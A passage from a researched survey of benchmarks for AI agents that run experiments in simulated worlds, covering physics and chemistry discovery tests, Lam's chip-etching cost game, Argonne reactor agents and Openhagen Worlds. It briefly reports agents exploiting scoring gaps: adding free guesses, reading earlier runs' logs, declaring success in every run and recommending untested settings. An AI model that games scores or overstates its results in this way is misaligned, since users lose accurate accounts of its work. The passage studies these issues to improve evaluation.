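Agents showed the same habit in ChemDeduce, Cai and colleagues' test with 200 unlabelled substances. Premature conclusions were the main kind of error among stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Time pressure can't explain these errors, because the agents didn't know they had only ten rounds.

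Other agents had the opposite problem. Kimi K3 used up its ten rounds without naming a substance in 60.2% of attempts, and GLM-5.2 did so in 49.5%. These attempts count as failures, so the overall score doesn't show how often a model is right when it does answer. GLM-5.2 identified only 39.5% of the substances, but 78% of the answers it gave were right, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 81%. Grok 4.3 answered more often than GLM-5.2 but was right only 47% of the time. A chemist who can run more tests when an agent is undecided might prefer GLM-5.2 to Grok 4.3, even though their overall scores differ only modestly.

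When Cai and colleagues raised the limit from ten rounds to 20 for three of the weaker models, accuracy improved, but raising it to 30 added little more. Beyond 20 rounds, the models seem to have been limited by their skill in choosing or interpreting experiments rather than by the number they could run.

### Choosing and interpreting experiments

Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs by Opus 4.7 in the world where the force switches between attraction and repulsion. Both began with a broad set of measurements. In one run, the agent noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, so it measured over much longer times and submitted the right law after four rounds. In the other, the early readings looked like simple attraction, and the agent then studied shorter and shorter times, during which the force hardly changes. Each result agreed with its theory, and in the fifth round it confidently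 submitted the wrong law.

Agents in the alien game made a similar mistake. They very often began by asking for an apple, and after the refusal some decided that the aliens reject words with a double p. Asking about more such words can only confirm that theory, whereas a word with a single p would have refuted it.

Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which a program picked the particles' starting positions at random, to measure how much an agent's choices contribute. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the positions themselves. The open-weight models did about equally well either way, so their own experiments were apparently no more informative than random ones.

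The researchers also examined 50 runs in which Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 failed to predict the motion. They used a model to assign one main cause to each failure, based on the record of the run.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program broke down when particles came close together | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments could not separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
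| Program did not match the agent's own explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the curve-fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

The agent failed more often because it never thought of the right kind of law than because its experiments fell short. In the world with three kinds of particle, all ten runs treated the particles as if they exerted the same force. Nine runs failed mainly because the agent's experiments couldn't distinguish between rival laws, and three mainly because it misjudged when to stop. These counts don't support Wiemann and colleagues' claim that insufficient experimentation is the primary cause of failure.

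Another 15 runs failed because of faults in the program. In one of the simpler worlds, GPT-5.5 found the correct force in four of five runs, but its programs went wrong when a particle passed straight through the source of the force. These were numerical programming errors, and a physicist who read the explanation would probably count the law as discovered. The counts are rough because Opus 4.7 sorted the failures, including its own, and many runs failed for more than one reason.

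Some agents had the right evidence but disregarded it. In one run in the world with invisible particles, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration several times larger than the visible particles could cause, but attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In another run, in the world with three kinds of particle, Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the particles exert different forces, then discarded the idea as overfitting (mistaking random variation for a pattern). Similarly, 58% of Kimi K3's wrong answers in ChemDeduce contradicted results it had already seen.

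Agents are sometimes right to suspect noise. In another simulated world, Wiemann and colleagues raised the noise to ten times its usual level, and Opus 4.7 recognised the problem, planned experiments to reduce its effect and still explained the world well. Even slight noise can hurt weaker models. In NewtonBench, GPT-5 mini lost 12 to 16% of its accuracy at a noise level of only 0.0001. The benchmark's main scores come from noise-free readings, and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which tests newer models on the benchmark, also leaves noise out. Scores from such tests probably overstate what the same agents could do with real instruments.

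### When agents can write code

An agent that can write programs to analyse its results doesn't necessarily discover more. In NewtonBench, a tool for running code raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8% to 18.9%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9% and GPT-5's slightly, from 75.9% to 73.3%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models use code for arithmetic they would otherwise get wrong, whereas stronger models use it to fit equations and settle for one that fits well enough. About 69% of the code that GPT-5 mini ran was for fitting equations, and only 2% was for testing a hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Flash also used fewer phrases such as "what if" in its reasoning once it had the tool, although the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

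ARIA also found mixed effects, in a task closer to process development. In its Alloy benchmark, the agent mixes 40 ingredients, setting each to a value between 0 and 1. Each experiment returns noisy readings of conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and corrosion resistance. The agent must find a mixture that does well on a hidden measure of quality. It can run 15 experiments without penalty, and each one after that lowers its score. Even two possible amounts of each ingredient would give 2⁴⁰ mixtures, or about a trillion. The agent should also repeat its most promising measurements, because the best of many noisy readings is usually partly due to luck.

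ARIA ran two OpenAI models and two Gemini models 50 times each in four set-ups, with and without code and with and without advice from earlier runs. Neither addition reliably improved the scores. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini's programs often searched enormous numbers of candidate mixtures and ran out of time or memory. GPT-5.4 tended to write short programs that made small changes to its best mixture so far. When it also had advice from earlier runs, it used only about 22 experiments per run. Which approach scores better depends partly on how heavily ARIA penalised each experiment, and a lighter penalty would favour Gemini's thorough search.

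For comparison, ARIA wrote an ordinary optimiser, a program that searches for the best mixture by a fixed method, without a language model. An agent that can't match it has gained nothing from its ability to reason, at least on this task. The comparison is demanding because the optimiser's writers understood the problem beforehand. In a real laboratory, researchers may not know which settings matter, and the goal may change as they learn more.

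### Guesses that cost nothing

ARIA's score for its five invented worlds counts only the rules that an agent gets right, so an agent that finds three rules and invents two more scores the same as one that reports three and says it doesn't know the rest. The best policy is therefore always to add another guess. In the alien game, Werbrouck and colleagues gave one point for each correct letter and took off half a point for each wrong one. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected value of p − 0.5(1 − p), so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one third. ARIA acknowledges the weakness and names a penalty for false rules as a goal for future versions. The missing penalty matters for the target ability because engineers who trust a false rule may build a process around it.

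Testing agents in a world with no hidden rules would show more directly whether they are guessing. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a simulated room with ordinary physics, three balls and a grey tile that has no effect on motion. Fourteen other rooms each change one physical law. If an agent reports an unusual law in the ordinary room, or says the tile affects motion, it has made that up.

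Agents can also get answers from sources other than their experiments. Some of ARIA's agents searched the logs of earlier attempts. ARIA doesn't call this cheating, because old logs are relevant evidence and a capable researcher would read them. But the score then no longer measures independent discovery. If an agent on its third run could read the logs of the first two, the best-of-three score would measure one long search instead of three short ones. When agents in the Alloy benchmark share advice, a filter removes exact amounts, so they can pass on a tip such as checking lucky readings but not the recipe.

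### Changing one law at a time

ARIA's worlds differ in subject, instruments and rules all at once, so it is hard to tell why an agent does well in one and badly in another. ChemWorld allows a cleaner comparison because Qiu and colleagues built it so that a researcher can change one hidden law and nothing else. They made six pairs of worlds this way, keeping the agent's instructions, instruments, budget, scoring rule and random noise the same within each pair.

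An agent may make a mistake in one world but not in the other, which could make the noise in later readings differ between the two. To prevent this, when ChemWorld rejects a command, it resets its random-number generator to where it was before the attempt. ChemWorld can also replay an entire run exactly, including failed commands, so a researcher can re-examine a surprising result.

A real agent will probably change its plan as soon as a reading differs, so researchers would need to run it many times in both worlds and compare the averages. As in the doping test, a lower average in the altered world could mean that the agent relied on textbook laws or that the new law was harder to find. An equal average could mean that the agent discovered the change or that the change made little difference to the task.

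Qiu and colleagues have not made this comparison. They ran one agent through one complete world to check that the interface works, and they say that ranking agents and testing transfer to physical laboratories are outside the scope of their paper. ChemWorld therefore offers no evidence yet that an agent that adapts to an altered law in software would do better with real chemicals.

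## Simulated manufacturing tools where every experiment has a price

Most tests in invented worlds limit the number of experiments but count each one equally. In a chip factory, one experiment can cost more than $1,000 in wafers, machine time and microscopy. Engineers there can usually find settings that work eventually, so the main concern is how much they spend on the search. Lam Research, an American maker of chip-manufacturing machines, built a game that scores players on this spending. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) defines the score, called cost-to-target, as the total price of the experiments needed to reach a specified result.

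### The etching game

The player has to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. A mask with a round opening covers the film, and a plasma (an electrically charged gas) eats away the material under the opening. The player chooses a recipe of 11 settings, including the pressure, the flow of five gases and the temperature of the wafer. A simulator then returns six measurements and a picture of the hole in cross-section.

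All six measurements have to be in range at once. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), which later reused the targets, lists them. The hole must be 2,250 to 2,750 nanometres deep, and 190 to 210 nanometres wide both at the top and at its widest point. Its width near the bottom must be within 15 nanometres of its width at the top. The etch must also remove more than 100 nanometres a minute and leave more than 350 of the mask's original 750 nanometres. These goals conflict. For example, some of the gases deposit a film that protects the mask, but too much film blocks the hole.

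Each recipe costs $1,000, and each batch costs another $1,000. Four recipes therefore cost $5,000 in one batch and $8,000 in separate batches, but a player who orders them separately can learn from each result before choosing the next. When Kanarik and colleagues tried 35,000 random recipes, about one (0.003%) met the target. At that rate, random guessing would take about 33,000 recipes on average and cost at least $33 million.

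Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They ordered four recipes per batch on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to get the last measurements into range without pushing others out. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Gu and colleagues report that a senior engineer ran 84 trials, which would cost exactly that amount if ordered in 21 batches of four.

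The engineers competed against three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for expensive experiments. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next recipe, favouring settings with promising or uncertain predicted results. The algorithms had no training and did not use the pictures. Each run started with 32 random recipes and then added one at a time. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run that reached $105,000 without success. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer, 11 of them by the same algorithm. The researchers let one run continue past that limit, and it met the target at $739,000.

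In Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, an interview, Keren Kanarik says that the algorithms "just got lost" early on because they had no idea which regions to rule out. The comparison also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. They were measured against the best of six engineers, so a run that would have finished at $150,000 counted as a failure even if it would have beaten a junior engineer. The batch charge also limited how many recipes they could test. After spending $33,000 on the opening batch, an algorithm could afford only 35 more recipes at $2,000 each before it lost, for a total of 67 compared with the engineer's 84.

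A contest like this would be unaffordable with real wafers. The 287 failed runs alone would have cost about $30 million. According to slides from Lam Research, a real recipe costs $1,000 and takes half a day, while a simulated one costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes, after about $100,000 of programming to set up the simulation. The engineer's 84 recipes would cost about $9 to simulate.

Results also vary less in the simulator than in a factory. Lam Research's *Chips Making Chips* (2023) gives the game's added variability as "none", and rounding in the simulation moves a typical result by only about 2 nanometres. On real equipment, wafers differ and machines drift, so a player would have to pay for some recipes twice to check whether an improvement was real. Richard Gottscho, a co-author of the study, acknowledges in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* that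 the virtual process is "not precisely predictive". He argues it is still useful for comparing methods, which seems reasonable as long as the simulated problem is difficult in the same ways as the real one.

### Why the cost curve is V-shaped

Kanarik and colleagues then had an algorithm take over partway from the best engineer. They cut the record of the engineer's winning game at five points, labelled A to E. At each point, an algorithm received all the engineer's results so far and narrower ranges for the settings. For example, the engineer limited pressure to between 12 and 30 millitorr, while the machine allowed 5 to 120.

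Much of the engineer's contribution was ruling out poor recipes, and the narrower ranges helped even without an algorithm. Within them, 0.27% of random recipes met the target, 90 times the original share. The researchers estimate that random guessing inside the ranges would beat the engineer 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did without help.

With a handover at point A, the three algorithms beat the engineer in 20%, 43% and 42% of runs. Later handovers were cheaper up to point C, where the best algorithm reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, including the engineer's share. After point C the cost rose again, so a graph of cost against the time of handover is shaped like a V. The total has two parts:

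total cost = H + A(H)

H is the amount the engineer spends on experiments, and A(H) is the amount the algorithm then spends. Waiting longer to switch to the algorithm lowers the total cost only if another $1,000 of the engineer's experiments saves the algorithm more than $1,000. This happens early in the game, when the engineer is finding the right region. Near the target, settings affect one another, so an engineer who changes one or two at a time makes slow progress. Each recipe still adds its full price to H but hardly lowers A(H). The algorithms suit this stage better because they change many settings at once.

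If experiments were free, the right side of the V would disappear, because extra data would add nothing to the total cost. Kanarik and colleagues also expect it to fade with a looser target, because the engineer would reach that target before the slow stage began.

The $52,000 is probably an optimistic forecast for a new project. It comes from the best of three algorithms at the best of five handover points, and the researchers could identify that combination only after running them all. An engineer in the middle of a real project doesn't know whether point C has passed. Kanarik and colleagues found that the savings varied with the engineer and the algorithm, and they leave open how to predict when to hand over.

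### Later attempts

The Lam study predates tests of language-model agents on such tasks. These agents would be interesting to test because they are trained on text about how pressure and gas flow affect an etch, knowledge the algorithms lacked. Nobody appears to have published such an agent's score on this game, and Lam's simulator is proprietary.

Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, tried a different method on the same targets. They trained a small neural network to produce a recipe for a desired hole. They first trained it on an emulator, a fast imitation of the etching machine, and then adjusted it using results from the machine, which was also simulated. The network met all six targets after five iterations with the simulated machine. They compare this with 84 iterations for a senior engineer and at least 20 for Lam's combination of engineer and algorithm.

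These numbers are not comparable. The 84 and the 20 come from Lam's simulator, whereas Gu and colleagues used artificial data designed to resemble etching recipes, which may be an easier problem. Their count also excludes the data used to train the emulator. And an iteration is not the same as a recipe, because each iteration uses the machine's derivatives, meaning how much every measurement would change if each setting changed slightly. Software can calculate these, but on a real etcher they have to be estimated, most simply by running one recipe and then 11 more with a different setting changed in each. Five iterations would then take 60 recipes and cost $65,000 at Lam's prices, more than the combined method's $52,000.

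*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to run experiments in lithography, the step that projects a pattern onto the wafer. Light blurs small shapes, so engineers distort the mask in advance to make the printed shapes come out right. The rules for these distortions can run to thousands of lines. The agent worked on 20 small patches of layout, ten of transistor gates and ten of metal wiring. For each patch, it could test ten changes to the rules with Calibre, a commercial Siemens program that simulates the printed result. After each test, the agent wrote down what it had learned, and it consulted these notes before the next test. The table shows the worst edge error in each patch, averaged across patches, in nanometres.

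| Method | Gates | Metal wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rules | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Best rival agent | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| VPEvolve without memory of earlier tests | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 | 15.7 |

Bayesian optimisation did badly partly because it could adjust only a fixed set of general settings, while the agents could also write rules for particular shapes. The result is therefore better evidence of the value of writing new rules than of which method searches better. VPEvolve without its memory still achieved 79% of the improvement on gates and 93% on wiring, so the memory doesn't explain most of its lead. The engineering advice and layout tools that both versions share probably matter more.

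Every method had the same number of Calibre runs, but they made different numbers of language model calls. VPEvolve made 1,295 calls, the best rival agent made 524, and Bayesian optimisation made none. More calls did not guarantee a better result, since another rival made 1,833 and did worse than both VPEvolve and the best rival agent. Still, a company that paid more for model calls than for Calibre runs might rank the methods differently.

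The limit of ten tests also stopped some searches while they were still improving. In a longer trial with a different language model, the worst error on one wiring patch fell from 12.5 nanometres after 57 tests to 10.9 after 100. In the main comparison, Li, Dong and colleagues ran each method only once per patch. They did not include a human engineer, so the comparison doesn't show whether ten tests is few or many by professional standards.

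### Argonne's simulated and real reactors

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have tested agents on atomic layer deposition, which Werbrouck and colleagues also simulated. The method alternates two gases to build up a material layer by layer. Too short a dose of gas leaves gaps in the layer, and too long a dose wastes gas and time.

In Yanguas-Gil's test of reactor commands, nine language models scored 0.96 on average when the request named the gases and 0.82 when it named only the film and left the model to choose the gases. Without GPT-3.5, the oldest model, the averages would be 0.98 and 0.87. Newer models were not always better at choosing the gases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78, below Claude Sonnet 4's 0.85. The models did worst on rarely published processes and on chemistry that looks wrong at first, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal.

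Another test asks an agent to find good dose times by experiment. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 chose doses for a virtual reactor, saw how much film each cycle added, and either asked for more experiments or declared the process finished. For the simplest processes, the growth per cycle is

growth = G × (1 − e^(−k₁t₁))(1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)))

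G is the growth of a complete layer, t₁ and t₂ are the two dose times, and k₁ and k₂ are the speeds of the two reactions. With speeds of 5 and 4 per second, one-second doses give 97.5% of a complete layer, and two-second doses give 99.96%. The agent has to decide when the extra growth is too small to justify a longer dose.

The table shows averages over ten runs for a process in which both reactions are slow. The agents started from a suggested dose that was either far too short or closer to the right length.

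| Model | Suggested doses | Experiments used | Share of a complete layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.2 seconds | 26 | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2 seconds | 18 | 86% |
| o3 | 2 seconds | 10 | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 2 seconds | 8 | 99% |

The agents declared success in all 40 runs. Starting from the short suggestion, GPT-5 ran fewer experiments than o3, partly because it stopped further from the goal. Across the ten o3 runs from that suggestion, the recommended dose of the first gas averaged 3.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.0. In three of ten runs on a faster process, o3 recommended doses it had never tried.

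Agents often missed a fault that is revealed only by long doses, which use more time and gas. Yanguas-Gil gave some processes a leak, in which traces of the second gas remain during the first dose and the film never stops growing. At the lowest level tested, the leak adds 0.05 ångströms per second to a layer of about 1 ångström, so the layer looks about 5% too thick after a one-second dose and 75% too thick after a 15-second dose. Only three of ten runs recognised this leak. With larger leaks, five or six did, and the runs that tried longer doses were more likely to be right. An agent under pressure to save time or gas would have even less reason to try long doses.

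For most processes, the agents needed about 10 to 15 experiments, while an earlier Bayesian search at Argonne needed nearly ten times as many. However, that search also had to find the pauses between doses, which the agents did not have to do. Yanguas-Gil concludes that language models have no significant advantage over conventional programs for routine tuning. They do add the ability to act on requests in plain language.

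Argonne also has a real reactor, but it has played a different part in each project.

| Work | What makes the decisions | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning doses and pauses (2022) | Program with fixed rules | Simulator, then real reactor |
| Turning requests into commands (2026) | Language models | Real reactor, with scores from a separate comparison with correct commands |
| Tuning doses (2026) | o3 and GPT-5 | Simulator only |

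Of the three works, only *Experimental platform and digital twin for AI-driven materials optimization and discovery* (Yanguas-Gil, Letourneau and colleagues, 2022) took an optimiser from the simulator to the reactor. It reports that the program worked on the real machine and estimates that it was 100 times faster than a human operator, but gives no figures for how close the program's settings came to the best ones. The team also chose one of the best-understood processes in the field, and a person supervised throughout because one of the gases catches fire in air.

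Yanguas-Gil, Jones and Kim later connected a language-model agent to the reactor, which grew films from the agent's commands. However, the scores of 0.96 and 0.82 come from checking commands against the right answers, which doesn't require a reactor. The published results on tuning by language models come entirely from the simulator.

### Cost-to-target and the choice of prices

A pass rate is the share of attempts that reach the target within some limit. If Lam had set the limit at $1 million, the engineer's $105,000 game and the algorithm's $739,000 run would both have passed. Cost-to-target shows that the algorithm spent about seven times as much as the engineer. Agents also score better on this measure by choosing informative experiments, even when every agent succeeds.

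The measure only works if a verifier decides when the target has been met. Argonne's agents decided this themselves, so an agent could appear cheap by giving up early. Unfinished runs are also a problem. Most of Lam's unaided algorithms never finished, so we know only that their median cost exceeds $105,000. Reporting the pass rate alongside the cost would keep a method from looking cheap just because its few successes were quick.

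Prices can determine which method costs less. Suppose an algorithm needs only 50 recipes but orders them one at a time, while the engineer needs 84 in 21 batches. If a recipe costs $1,000, the algorithm costs less only when the price of a batch is low enough.

| Price of a batch | Engineer | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84,000 | $50,000 |
| $1,000 | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| $2,000 | $126,000 | $150,000 |

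The algorithm wins when a batch costs less than about $1,170. Lam based its prices on actual costs but left out the engineers' salaries, and including them would favour an earlier handover. In Argonne's reactor, a sensor weighs the film as it grows, so another run costs much less than a new wafer. That favours methods that run many small experiments. The same issue arises without dollar prices, as in ARIA's alloy task, where the first 15 experiments are free.

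Cost-to-target also treats every recipe that meets the target as equally good. If a factory uses the winning recipe on 100,000 wafers, and it costs $1 more per wafer than another acceptable recipe, the factory spends an extra $100,000, nearly as much as the engineer's whole search cost. *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach* (2025) considers the cost of running a process instead of the cost of experiments. Its agents tune a simulated chemical process for higher yield, lower running cost, or more yield per unit of running cost.

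Test designers could publish the number of recipes, batches and hours for each run, so that a company could apply its own prices. But recalculating the cost of an old game may not show how players would have done at those prices, because players adapt to the prices they face. If batches had been free, Lam's engineers would have had little reason to order four recipes at a time, and they might have needed fewer than 84 recipes.

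## Whether cheap tasks can measure general ability

A low cost-to-target in Lam's etching game is evidence of skill at etching, or at most at tuning machines. Some test designers hope for a broader conclusion. They argue that an agent that solves many kinds of problems, with rules it can't have memorised, must be good at working out how new systems behave, and that this ability would also help in a real laboratory.

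Variety supports this argument only if an agent without general ability would fail the problems for separate reasons. Suppose an agent with general ability has an 80% chance of passing a test in an unfamiliar field, and an agent without it has a 30% chance. One pass multiplies the odds in favour of general ability by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and three passes in independent fields multiply them by about 19. But if an agent can pass all three tests with the same trick, the second and third passes leave the factor at about 2.7.

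An agent may also score high for reasons other than general ability. It may have recalled the answers, used shortcuts, trained on similar tasks, or had a bigger budget than the agents it is compared with.

### The admission rule in Openhagen Worlds

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes a set of tests designed with these explanations in mind. It has 27 families of problems, such as finding a faulty part in a circuit or working out the steps of a chemical reaction. In each, a program generates a hidden system, the agent runs experiments within a budget, and a verifier marks its final answer right or wrong. In one easy problem, one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the agent may run five tests, each on any mixture of samples. Five tests are just enough if each one halves the number of samples that could be contaminated. The agent always sees the complete scoring rule, so it can't fail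 because of an unstated requirement.

The families have 178 difficulty levels between them. Lorup admits a level only after running several hand-written programs on 64 trial instances. The scripted solver, which reasons as a good experimenter would, must succeed on at least 75%. The best policy that doesn't reason, such as testing things in a fixed order, must succeed on no more than 25%. Each known shortcut, such as submitting the correct answer to a different instance, must succeed on no more than 35%.

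The measured success rates are imprecise because there are only 64 instances. A success rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/64). The table shows the effect of this imprecision for a program that only just meets its requirement.

| Program | Requirement | Standard error | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted solver | At least 48 of 64 | 5.4 points | 63% to 84% |
| Best non-reasoning policy | At most 16 of 64 | 5.4 points | 16% to 37% |
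| Each shortcut | At most 22 of 64 | 5.9 points | 24% to 47% |

A non-reasoning policy with a true success rate of 30% would pass the check about 23% of the time. It would pass twice in a row only about 5% of the time, and Lorup checked the 86 hardest levels on two separate sets of 64. Most of the measured rates are also well within the limits, and no non-reasoning policy exceeded 19% on any level. Sampling error matters most for the best shortcut, which reached 33%, but even a true rate of 47% would be far below the scripted solver's rate.

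The rule makes high scores more informative than low ones. An agent using a shortcut that works 35% of the time would solve about 29 of 84 problems. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71, more than such a shortcut could explain. A score of 32 would be much weaker evidence of reasoning because it is close to 29.

Lorup acknowledges that the rule can't exclude shortcuts nobody has thought of. The rule also allows at least one known shortcut. In some multi-stage problems, the agent has to tune two nested controllers, and tuning the outer one as if the inner one were perfect succeeds on 44% to 72% of trial instances. Lorup reports this shortcut but doesn't count it against the 35% limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved between 11% and 33% of the same kinds of problem, so the shortcut would have outperformed it.

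A problem can also pass the rule without testing how well an agent chooses experiments. Lorup wrote a program that runs every allowed experiment in a fixed order, then analyses the results as the scripted solver would. It solved 98% to 100% of the problems about telling rival mechanisms apart, but only 2% to 28% of those about finding a rule for number triples. An agent that does well on the mechanism problems may therefore be good at analysis but poor at planning. The number-triple problems deserve more weight when the aim is to measure how well an agent chooses experiments.

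### Remembered answers and remembered methods

An agent can't recall the answers in Openhagen Worlds, because a secret key generates the final instances. Lorup also excluded famous puzzles, such as finding one false coin among twelve. But an agent can still recall a method. Halving a group of suspects is a textbook technique, as simulated annealing is for the adder. Lorup tried to make some problems harder by adding hidden structure, such as a stated number of wrong test results, but GPT-6.1 Sol still solved seven or eight out of eight each time. When it could run code, it searched through all the possible explanations, as the scripted solver does.

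Much of engineering is choosing the right known method for an unfamiliar problem, so this success is evidence of a useful general skill. It is weaker evidence that an agent could cope when no known method fits, or when nobody has told it what kinds of rule are possible.

BuilderBench, a simulated world of toy blocks, makes recalled methods less useful. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach describe it in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*. It has more than 50 tasks, in which an agent controls a robot arm and has to place blocks at given positions so that they stay there. The physics is ordinary and surely covered in the model's training data. The hard part is working out how to build each structure, which may need a counterweight or temporary scaffolding. Ghugare and colleagues argue that there are too many possible structures for anyone to memorise how to build them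 all.

In one task, two cubes must rest side by side on a third, forming a T. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies 2 centimetres from the middle of the lower one, exactly above its edge, and a slight nudge tips it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 4 × √2 / 2 = 2.83 centimetres from the middle and support both upper cubes. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts and could keep notes between them. It noticed that the cubes were barely balanced, but kept trying to place them more carefully and never turned the lower one.

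Another task requires two cubes to stay in mid-air, one above the other. The robot can do this by stacking them and holding both in its gripper. The agent guessed that an invisible base would support them, although its first attempt had already left the cubes on the ground. Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents nearly always chose the action they expected to succeed immediately and rarely experimented to learn.

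Low scores also have other possible explanations. The agents mostly received the positions of the blocks as text, and they had no training in fine control of a robot arm. These limits can't fully explain the low scores, since the agents built some easy structures with up to nine cubes. The age of the results is a bigger reason for caution, because the models were the strongest of March 2026 and results on other novelty tests have changed greatly since then.

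### Training on similar tasks

Keeping test instances secret doesn't stop an agent from practising on similar ones. Lorup measured the effect of such practice on a small model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model attempted many problems, and Lorup then trained it further on its successful attempts and some by two stronger models. The training excluded several families of problems. The table compares the model's success on new instances before and after training.

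| Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve trained families | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| Group testing (one of the twelve) | 32.6% | 80.4% |
| Three held-out families | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Counterfeit coin (held out) | 9.7% | 25.0% |
| Telling mechanisms apart (held out) | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| Working out a simple machine's rules (held out) | 0% | 0% |

The model improved at least as much on the held-out families as on the trained ones, but this may not reflect a gain in general ability, because Lorup deliberately included a similar family in the training set for each held-out one. For example, finding a counterfeit coin with a balance is much like finding a contaminated sample with pooled tests. With only three held-out families, the data are also consistent with no overall gain on families of this kind.

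Part of the improvement was in giving valid commands. Before training, 59% of the model's attempts at group testing ended because it failed to give one. Excluding group testing, the average gain on the trained families was only 3.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the model answered 155 correctly before training and 156 after, so there is no sign that it got better at science in general.

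A second experiment produced a much larger but narrower effect. Lorup trained the same small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and discourages failed ones. In the training problems, which came from a family outside the main set, the agent checks a scientific claim by analysing the data and then planning and running a repeat experiment. Success on new problems from this family rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. Success on a second laboratory family, which involves comparing two measuring methods, went from 14.1% to 12.5%.

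On a wider test of laboratory data analysis, the trained model's score rose from 50.1% to 60.5%, mostly because it finished more questions. On the questions it answered both before and after training, its accuracy rose only from 64.2% to 64.5%.

The training took about nine hours on a single graphics processor. Afterwards, the small model scored well above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the first family, where Flash scored 44.6% under the same tight limits on reasoning length. Flash scored 84.9% on the wider test, which had a more generous limit. Someone comparing the two on the first family alone would have chosen the wrong model for most other laboratory work.

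"Held out" can mean different things. Success on new instances of a trained task family shows only that the agent didn't memorise particular answers. Success on new families is better evidence of general ability, and the best evidence comes from families in a field that isn't closely related to anything in the training data. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training data contains.

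### Unequal budgets

How much reasoning a model is allowed to do can affect its score more than which model is used. Lorup gave several systems the same 84 hard problems, which came from 14 families with one problem at each of six difficulty levels.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, default effort, up to 16,384 tokens per step | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort, up to 393,216 tokens per step | 57 |
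| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort, no limit set by Lorup | 71 |
| Scripted solver | 79 |

Flash trailed GPT-6.1 Sol by 39 problems with the tight limit and by 14 with the looser one, so nearly two thirds of the apparent difference between the models came from Flash's settings. Lorup changed the effort setting and the token limit together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The comparison was also unfair to Flash because Lorup had adjusted these levels until they were hard for Flash.

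The longest problems remained the hardest even with more reasoning. They require the agent to answer eight or more questions, one after another, about the same hidden system. Old results disappear from view, and the agent must choose what to record in a notebook. With the bigger budget, Flash solved 7 of the 14 problems, up from 2. GPT-6.1 Sol solved only 8, while the scripted solver solved 13. Success can drop abruptly as problems get longer. In the group-testing family, under the tight limit, Flash solved every problem with three stages, 96% of those with five, and 6% of those with eight.

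Lorup examined 32 failures by GPT-6.1 Sol on even longer problems. In 29 of them, the agent wrote fewer notes than the notebook had room for, then ran out of experiments while rediscovering what it had forgotten. This is a weakness, but a laboratory could remove much of it by storing every reading in a database that the agent can search. A low score on these problems may therefore underestimate what the agent would achieve with ordinary record-keeping.

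The same issue led to a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple grid games that come with no instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, withholds many of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, presents them as a more direct test of adapting to the unknown than the fixed puzzles of earlier versions.

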